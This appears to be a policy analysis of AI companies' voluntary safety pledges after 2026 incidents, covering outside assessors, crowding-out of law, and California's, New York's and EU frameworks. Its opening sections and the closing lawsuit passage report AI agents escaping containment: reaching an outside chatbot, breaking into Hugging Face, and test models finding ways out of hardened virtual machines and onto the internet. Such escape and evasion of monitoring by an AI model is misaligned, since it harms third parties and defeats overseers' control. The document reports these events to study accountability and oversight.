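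A second incident soon tested these arrangements when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert was top priority, staff missed their deadline by about two hours.

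OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains frontier models without internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the company set its own models to attack the new barriers and that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

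OpenAI's November document on frontier risk divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Staff use matters because it gives a model access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. The company may also halt training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls below its standard. Its September call for a safety case before training continues was less definite, because OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and had not yet written the rules.

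On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will examine its work from within. Each has an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic had gone further a month earlier. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, carrying out a commitment Dario Amodei made in September. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).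 METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

| Promise | Does it go beyond earlier ones? | Who can check it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pause if staff can't clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | Yes | OpenAI, and assessors if their scope includes it | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: train frontier models offline | Yes | OpenAI, and assessors if their scope includes it | OpenAI |
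| OpenAI: safety case before training continues | Yes, but still a goal | Nobody until the rules exist | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: safety review between stages | Partly, since the 2025 framework already required safeguards before some releases | An internal advisory group and a board committee | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: four embedded assessors | Yes, in access and publication | The assessors | OpenAI, within the terms of its agreements |
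| Anthropic: employee-like access for METR | Yes, in access and publication | METR | Anthropic |

The table omits the pauses because they were actions rather than promises. OpenAI did not promise to pause for a set time after the next incident. Letting outsiders publish goes beyond the September accord, which doesn't require auditors' findings to be public.

Before the incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each already given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

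### What outsiders have found so far

Sharing records with METR helped uncover an incident before METR had published anything about it. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling files for METR in August noticed a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

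METR's first published test of Anthropic's claims after the announcement came on 20 October. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

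The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review provides little evidence about employee-like access, because METR had agreed to do the review before that arrangement existed. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. So a company can let an evaluator publish severe criticism that it could have blocked, though one such decision doesn't show what the company would do if the criticism threatened a release.

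METR had far more access for a second assessment, published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it internal data on computing, training and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

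Anthropic's framework uses a doubling in the pace of research to help decide which models its promises to delay cover. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version estimated a speedup of just under a factor of two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

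The public can check much less of this second assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. The work had been going on for months, so it may have started under older terms. METR did list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

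In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check. Gyges pointed out that some METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees, that METR shares a building with some of them, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR itself disclosed the social ties and the shared building. Its reviews since then are fairly good evidence that these ties don't prevent it from criticising Anthropic, but they don't address Anthropic's power to revoke METR's authority.

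### Deepening under pressure or reversible steps

The companies gave something up to adopt the new measures. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI also said it would not pass the cost of its extra monitoring on to customers. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, but paused general releases of new advanced models three months later. Practice at both companies has deepened, since neither was taking these measures before the summer.

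The dates allow a more sceptical reading, because a company facing possible lawsuits and legislation gains from looking responsible whether or not it plans to keep its promises. On 30 September, METR's president told a Senate hearing on "Rogue AI" that it was critical for policymakers to have reliable facts about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OpenAI announced its four assessors on the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. It must have negotiated with the assessors beforehand, so the lawsuit itself is unlikely to have been the cause, but the companies had known for months that lawsuits and legislation were possible.

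OpenAI also resumed its commercial plans quickly. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing its first pause, it published the safeguards it planned to release Astra with.

We can't tell from the timing of a promise whether safety or legal concerns prompted it, because a serious incident alarms a company's engineers and its lawyers at about the same time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require developers to secure the systems they control, but the motive for that request is also unclear. A company would have little reason to ask for rules if it only wanted to avoid them, though it might do so to help write rules it expected anyway.

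The new practices look real, but little stops the companies from abandoning them, and the pressure to keep them may ease before that changes. Nine months after Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry had an institute that inspected every operator. Five months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic have separate agreements with assessors, and the standards body they are planning with Google does not exist yet.

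### What to look for by the end of 2027

If OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework requires offline training, monitoring and the half-hour deadline, the company will have to weaken a public document to abandon them. If the framework only describes them as current practice, the company can drop them without breaking a promise.

The assessors' experience would be better evidence. If an assessor published a damaging finding shortly before an important release and still had access six months later, the arrangement would be hard to explain as public relations. The sceptical reading would gain support if a company ended an assessor's access after criticism, narrowed the assessor's scope or redacted more from each report. It would also gain support if OpenAI's arrangement never got past its first phase.

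The reviews would also have to be comparable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If METR measured the same things every six months, such as the share of internal work that Anthropic monitors and how quickly staff respond to alerts, readers could see whether Anthropic kept up its practices as attention faded.

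The amount of computing OpenAI uses for monitoring, which it could publish each quarter, may be the clearest sign of whether its measures outlast the pressure that produced them. They would have done so if the lawsuit ended, Congress passed nothing and a rival took the lead, yet monitoring still added about a fifth to the computing used for the work it covers. If new laws required the same measures before then, nobody could tell whether the company would have kept them voluntarily.

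## Whether pledges take the place of law

The prospect of new laws gave AI companies a reason to promise more in 2026, but these voluntary pledges could crowd out binding law by reducing the demand for it or the chance that it will pass. For example, a voter who hears that developers have agreed to hire auditors may stop asking for a law, and a senator may decide that a law is less urgent.

### Offering just enough to prevent a law

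*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how an industry might deliberately prevent a law by regulating itself. People who want a law have to organise, hire lobbyists and follow the issue for years, so they will campaign only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the time and expense. An industry can prevent the campaign by giving them part of what they want in advance, so that the rest no longer justifies the effort.

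Suppose AI companies do no extra safety testing, and a law would require ten weeks of it for each new model. The public values each week at $10 million. A campaign for the law would cost $40 million and would certainly succeed, so without a pledge the public would campaign and end up $60 million better off. If the companies first promise *v* weeks and keep their word, the law would add only 10 − *v* weeks. In millions of dollars, the campaign then pays only while

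10 × (10 − *v*) > 40,

which means while *v* is below six. The companies promise six weeks, and nobody campaigns. The public gets $60 million worth of testing for nothing, which is what it would have gained from the law after paying for the campaign. The companies avoid four weeks of testing.

If the campaign had only a 50% chance of success, a pledge of two weeks would be enough to prevent it. The public would still prefer the pledge, because two certain weeks are worth $20 million to it, while the campaign would gain it only $10 million on average. If the chance were one in three, the campaign would not be worth its cost even without a pledge, so the companies would promise nothing.

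In these examples a pledge never leaves the public worse off, but that depends on the companies keeping it and on the campaigners caring about everyone the law would protect. The table shows what happens, in millions of dollars, when either condition fails.

| Case | Weeks promised | Public's gain from the pledge | Public's gain from campaigning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign certain to succeed | 6 | 60 | 60 |
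| Campaign has an even chance | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Certain to succeed, but companies do only one of the promised weeks | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Certain to succeed, and each week is worth another 10 to people outside the campaign | 6 | 120 | 160 |

The last row probably describes AI better than the first. An AI catastrophe could harm people in countries that have no say in American law, and American campaigners may give those people little weight when judging whether a pledge is good enough.

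Companies can also weaken a pledge after it has served its purpose. If the campaigners disband and the public loses interest, starting a new campaign might cost $80 million. The companies could then cut their testing from six weeks to two before a new campaign became worthwhile. A law would stay in force until somebody managed to repeal it.

By the same reasoning, pledges could deepen if models became more dangerous. If the public then valued each week at $20 million, the original campaign would be worth its cost until the companies promised eight weeks, so they would have to add two weeks to avoid the law. This works only while people notice the danger and could still get a law passed.

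Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory with data on toxic chemical releases. They used growing membership in conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies responded by cutting their releases. So companies seem to restrain themselves when threatened with regulation, but this doesn't show that their restraint prevented any laws.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later paper by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, adds consumer boycotts and the passage of time. In its model, self-regulation saves the cost of administering a law but causes delay. Companies restrain themselves to avoid regulation when a regulator is active, which benefits the companies, and otherwise to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits activists. Delay is especially harmful in AI because AI systems improve so quickly.

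### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether modest voluntary programmes reduce the demand for law. They ran experiments to measure how American voters, activists reached with the help of the bird conservation group Audubon, and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* adds that the research covered six environmental issues and describes it as a rare attempt to find out whether private rules change what voters want.

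Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter government rules. The results for activists and officials are more worrying because these groups follow the issues closely and have more influence over whether a bill gets written. But the experiments measured what people wanted after reading about a programme, and a legislature may act for many other reasons.

Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry had joined. Governments that broker AI pledges usually seek as many signatures as they can, and breadth may help a shallow pledge crowd out law. By that reasoning, the White House accord would be more persuasive if Microsoft and Amazon had also signed it.

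Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer reached a similar conclusion about companies' conduct in other countries in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021). Their work was part of a Swiss research project described in NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*. But such initiatives don't eliminate the pressure. In November 2020, 50.7 percent of Swiss voters backed a proposal to make companies liable for abuses abroad, although many large companies already had voluntary codes. The proposal failed because most cantons voted against it.

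Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on AI safety pledges, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could tell one group of respondents that leading developers had agreed to hire auditors, tell a second group the same thing but add that the auditors' findings would stay private, and tell a third group nothing, then ask all three whether they wanted a law. The environmental results may not carry over to AI, partly because people heard about the 2026 pledges in the same weeks as news of AI agents breaking into government websites.

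### California's bill of 2024

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, in August 2024. This was thirteen months after the first White House commitments and three months after the Seoul summit pledge, so legislators still thought a law was necessary after both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed both pledges, but they opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had also signed both, concluded after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. In reply, the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, used the pledges to argue for it, saying it would have large developers do what they had already promised to do.

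Newsom gave other reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Lobbying by companies and investors is a more obvious explanation for the veto than the companies' safety pledges. The pledges may have made the companies more credible as lobbyists, but that effect would be hard to detect.

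The companies' opposition to SB 1047 does show that they saw a difference between promising to test their models and being legally required to. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue over violations.

### The day of the White House accord

The events of 29 September 2026 look more like a pledge crowding out law. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI safety board with enforceable standards. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The same day, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the accord.

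House Speaker Mike Johnson provided the best evidence that politicians used the pledge as a reason not to legislate. Outside the White House, he did not commit to any bill and praised the industry's statement of principles, with its internal controls and layers of review. Trump answered "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked him why technology leaders should be trusted to regulate themselves.

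But the Senate's work on a bill had run into trouble before the accord existed. By 11 September, senators were already disagreeing over how far to go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Four days later, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 16 September, the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Mark Zuckerberg pitched the accord to Trump about a week later.

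On the morning of the signing, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Democrat working with him on a separate bill, said their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The White House had not released the accord's text by late that afternoon, when *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) described what was known of it.

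Cruz did not cite the accord among his reasons for blocking Warner's bill. He said the bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating in haste, and described AI as a race with China. These may not have been his real reasons, but he had favoured overriding state laws for two years, so the objections were not new.

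Even without the accord, Warner's bill would very probably not have become law. He had asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The ordinary route would probably have required 60 votes in the Senate, then a majority in the House and Trump's signature. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

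The accord could still help delay legislation. Cruz said his committee could take up a bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress. A senator who wanted to delay it again could argue that the companies needed time to hire their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI had also promised on 12 September to slow their development and give outside evaluators access to their systems, which may have made legislation seem less urgent.

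The bill's supporters did not change their minds. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock-market listings in history would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits. Andy Kim of New Jersey mentioned the steps some companies had taken but still backed the bill. Two days after Cruz's objection, Warner promised to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). Rugaber and colleagues reported that even Dario Amodei, who signed the accord for Anthropic, told reporters that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". But these people had already made up their minds, and a pledge is more likely to sway legislators who haven't.

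### If Congress overrides state laws

Federal efforts to override state AI laws have not relied much on the pledges either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of an override mostly argue, as Cruz did, that companies can't cope with different rules in every state and that the burden would help China.

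An override could still leave a pledge in place of a law, even if nobody mentioned the pledge in the debate. If Congress overrode the states' AI safety laws and passed nothing instead, California could no longer enforce its law on safety frameworks. The accord, which has no penalties, would then become one of the main remaining constraints on large developers in the United States.

In mid-September, Senate negotiators were considering a different exchange, in which a federal law would override state AI laws but also give companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Whether that would be better for the public than the state laws would depend on how strictly the government used its new powers.

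### Laws that came after pledges

Governments have adopted AI rules since the first pledges, which suggests that pledges don't reliably prevent laws. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Newsom signed a narrower successor to SB 1047 exactly a year after his veto. On 9 September 2026 he signed two more laws, on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Lau and colleagues also describe Florida's legal bid to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

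This record rules out the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, but it can't show that the pledges helped. The same public concern could have produced both the pledges and the laws. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of these pledges existed, so it didn't need them as a first step. Laws might also have come sooner or required more if companies had made no pledges.

Pledges may have more influence on what a law contains than on whether it passes. A legislator who starts from the companies' own frameworks can easily end up requiring every company to have a framework, while one who starts from the rules for aircraft or nuclear plants might require a minimum standard. California's 2025 law took the first approach, but Newsom's veto of a stronger bill is enough to explain that even if the pledges had no influence.

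### Companies that want their rivals bound

Defenders of pledges reply that legislators can learn what is feasible from what companies do voluntarily. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar point on the day of the accord. He wanted to convene the industry, find out which self-imposed rules companies could operate within, and perhaps develop a form of certification that state legislatures could learn from. Legislators can also compare a dozen published frameworks and ask a company why it cannot do what its competitor already does.

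A pledge can also give a company a reason to want a law. Suppose a careful developer spends $20 million testing each model and its rival spends nothing. A law that required the same tests would cost the careful developer nothing extra and take away its rival's advantage. Anthropic's endorsement of California's 2025 law fits this pattern, since the company had published a safety framework two years earlier.

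Competition law gives companies another reason to prefer a law to a voluntary pledge. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow down, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action that accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally coordinating the slowdown. A developer that delays a model because a law requires it has a much better defence than one that delays because its rivals agreed to do the same.

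But the careful developer has the most reason to support a law that requires the testing it already does. If a bill required $30 million of tests for each model, that developer would have to spend another $10 million and might join its rival in opposing it. A company may even support a weak federal law to head off stricter state ones, which would be the preemption model with a statute in place of the pledge. A developer's support for a bill is therefore better evidence that pledges lead to stricter rules when the bill would make that developer change its practices.

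## Writing pledges into law

California, New York and the European Union have each given legal force to safety frameworks that developers first published voluntarily. The laws allow governments to punish companies for conduct that used to do only some damage to their reputations. They have done less to make the frameworks stricter, because each company still sets its own danger thresholds.

The companies that made commitments to the White House in 2023 meant to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The pledge didn't specify which government had to act or who would judge whether the issues matched. California's law now covers risk assessment, security and public reporting, but it doesn't require research on cancer or climate change. A signatory could therefore argue that part of its pledge has expired, though a critic could still hold it to the rest.

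### What California took from the pledges

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, after vetoing the broader SB 1047. Its text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), explicitly builds on the pledges. Legislators found that major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into accountability the state can enforce.

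The main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework covering ten subjects, most of which come from the Seoul commitments, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. A developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law doesn't require it to hire an assessor.

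SB 53 has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to halt. Companies may leave a halting rule out of their frameworks, but if they include one, the state can enforce it.

SB 53 also contains duties that the pledges lacked:

- A company must follow its own framework, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- It must publish a report with each new model that summarises its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them.
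- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- It must not punish safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue over the framework and reporting duties, for up to $1 million per violation.

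SB 1047 would have required "reasonable care", a standard that its supporters said came from existing law, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). SB 53 mentions care only in its introductory findings, where legislators wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking it. Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, they cut the largest penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made risk assessments for internal models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the law was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

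Within a year, one of those cuts affected whether a real incident had to be reported. Legislators had narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under the final text, losing control of a model counts only if someone is injured or killed. Other harm usually counts only if it comes from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said Newsom should have signed the first one.

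OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then it was adding safeguards, so it had the usual reason for a careful developer to want its rivals bound by law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53's basic design. It argues that AI changes so fast that detailed rules might soon be wrong, but that waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions while the government collects evidence and checks their claims. The report also concludes that California needs better outside assessment and more information about serious incidents. The state needs both to verify companies' claims, so for now the law relies more on trust than on verification.

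### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost its strongest provision. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The amendments also cut the largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same reduction California had made.

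New York's act sets a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since enacted its own law on safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The European Union took a different legal route with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

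That chapter is the deepest of the three sets of rules. A signatory may develop or release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, which is close to the Seoul halting clause. The company still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, but a regulator can now question its judgement. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and, as Zhu notes, send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days.

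| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the pledges | Published framework, company's own thresholds | Published framework, company's own thresholds | Framework, company's own risk criteria, rule against proceeding if risk is unacceptable |
| Main additions | Duty to follow the framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Incident reports within 72 hours, a state oversight office | Reports to a regulator, outside evaluation in most cases |
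| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with an office in the financial regulator | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Commission able to fine since 2 August 2026 |

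### How the threat of law changed the EU's disinformation code

The EU had already used the prospect of a law to strengthen another voluntary code. In October 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a Code of Practice on Disinformation, which covered matters such as fake accounts and political advertising. Each company chose which commitments applied to it. When the European Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the signatories lacked common definitions and that nobody could measure their performance properly.

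In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which would allow it to fine very large platforms up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover for failing to manage risks such as disinformation. A few months later it published guidance on improving the code. The signatories agreed a new version in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, and the largest platforms had to report on their progress every six months. The companies had a good reason to accept more commitments, because they expected a law and following a recognised code would help them show that they complied with it.

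But some companies retreated as the code gained legal weight. Twitter left in May 2023, three months before the act's main duties began to apply to it. In January 2025 Google told the Commission it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the act's enforcement system. The Commission and national regulators approved the code's new role the next month, and it took effect on 1 July 2025. Since then, auditors have had to check each large platform against the commitments it has signed, so a company can't get a bad audit for a commitment it has dropped.

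Twitter was still subject to the law after it left the code. The Commission opened a case against the company, by then called X, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The fine didn't concern the promises X had abandoned. The threat of law had led to stricter requirements in the code, but the law itself enforced only the parts that legislators had made compulsory.

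The EU's AI code has the same weakness to a lesser degree. A developer can decline a whole chapter but, unlike the platforms, can't pick individual commitments within it.

### A reason to promise less

California's SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write undemanding ones. Suppose a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year plans to test each new model for ten weeks, but sees a one-in-five chance that competition will make it stop after six. If it promises ten weeks in its framework, it faces an expected penalty of up to $200,000 per model. If it promises six, it faces none, even though its plans are the same.

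Few companies of that size would rewrite a policy over $200,000. This developer earns the maximum penalty of $1 million in about half an hour. But a fine that small also gives it little reason to complete the tests when a release is urgent. Under the European maximum of 3 percent, the same broken promise could cost $600 million, or $120 million on average if the chance of a fine is one in five. Larger penalties make companies more likely to keep their promises, but they also discourage companies from making promises in the first place.

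A legal minimum would remove most of this problem. If the law required eight weeks of testing, the developer could not avoid liability by promising six. SB 53 has no such minimum. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that the law doesn't specify what standards or methods a framework should contain, but requires developers to follow whatever they have written.

SB 53 also lets a company weaken a commitment rather than break it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard that the justification has to meet. A developer could cut its testing from ten weeks to six, explain that rivals test for less time, and still comply fully.

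### What companies have done since January 2026

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework offers the closest test of whether companies promise less when a promise is enforceable. Anthropic first published it in December 2025 to meet its legal duties, and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy contained detailed plans for security audits, with independent checks of risk assessments, sampling to see whether controls worked, and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped these plans. According to Zhu, the most similar passage is now in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The state can probably enforce that sentence, but Anthropic could satisfy it with much less work than the old plans described.

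Anthropic has also changed the thresholds in the compliance framework. It revised its risk tiers in March 2026, then changed its thresholds for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons in June. In July it changed the research threshold again to match its voluntary policy, so on this point the legal document has followed the voluntary one rather than kept it from changing. Outsiders can't check whether these changes loosened or tightened the thresholds, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them.

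Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited competition, not legal liability, as its reason for dropping the pause commitment in February. The timing fits either explanation, since the company made the change less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Williams and Freund also noticed that the new Risk Reports contain much the same information as the summaries California requires and the safety reports the EU code requires. If so, the Risk Reports added less depth than they seemed to, because Anthropic had to prepare much of the material anyway. The main voluntary part is publishing them, whereas the Californian summaries are confidential.

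Microsoft's switch from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it yearly shows a legal minimum weakening a promise. SB 53 and the EU code both require a yearly review, but Microsoft could have kept reviewing its framework twice a year under either.

Changes at xAI give mixed evidence on whether law deepens pledges. Two days before SB 53 took effect, the company published a version of its framework that mostly added or strengthened commitments. But in June 2026 it replaced its limit on dishonest answers with a general standard that closely follows the wording of the EU code. The new standard suits a regulator's checklist but gives outsiders no figure to test.

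Across all the frameworks, weakenings made up a slightly smaller share of changes to existing commitments after SB 53 took effect than before, so the law hasn't led to an obvious general weakening of commitments. It may still have encouraged companies to put general statements in the documents a state can enforce and specific ones in documents they regard as voluntary. Dividing statements this way doesn't protect a company completely, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

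### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for hacking ability. The group argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance".

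Before SB 53, this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word. Now whether a company is fined can depend on what a sentence in its framework means, so OpenAI has a reason to clarify the sentence, and to do it in a way that requires less. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" (quoted in Fortune (2026)). The Attorney General's office replied only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

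### California's suit against OpenAI

When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, he led with laws older and broader than SB 53. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which bans deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

The suit relies partly on OpenAI's public statements. According to the complaint, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it was ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta calls these assurances misleading and also alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies. A voluntary promise can therefore create legal risk, even where no AI law mentions it, if a company says it is taking a precaution when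 it isn't.

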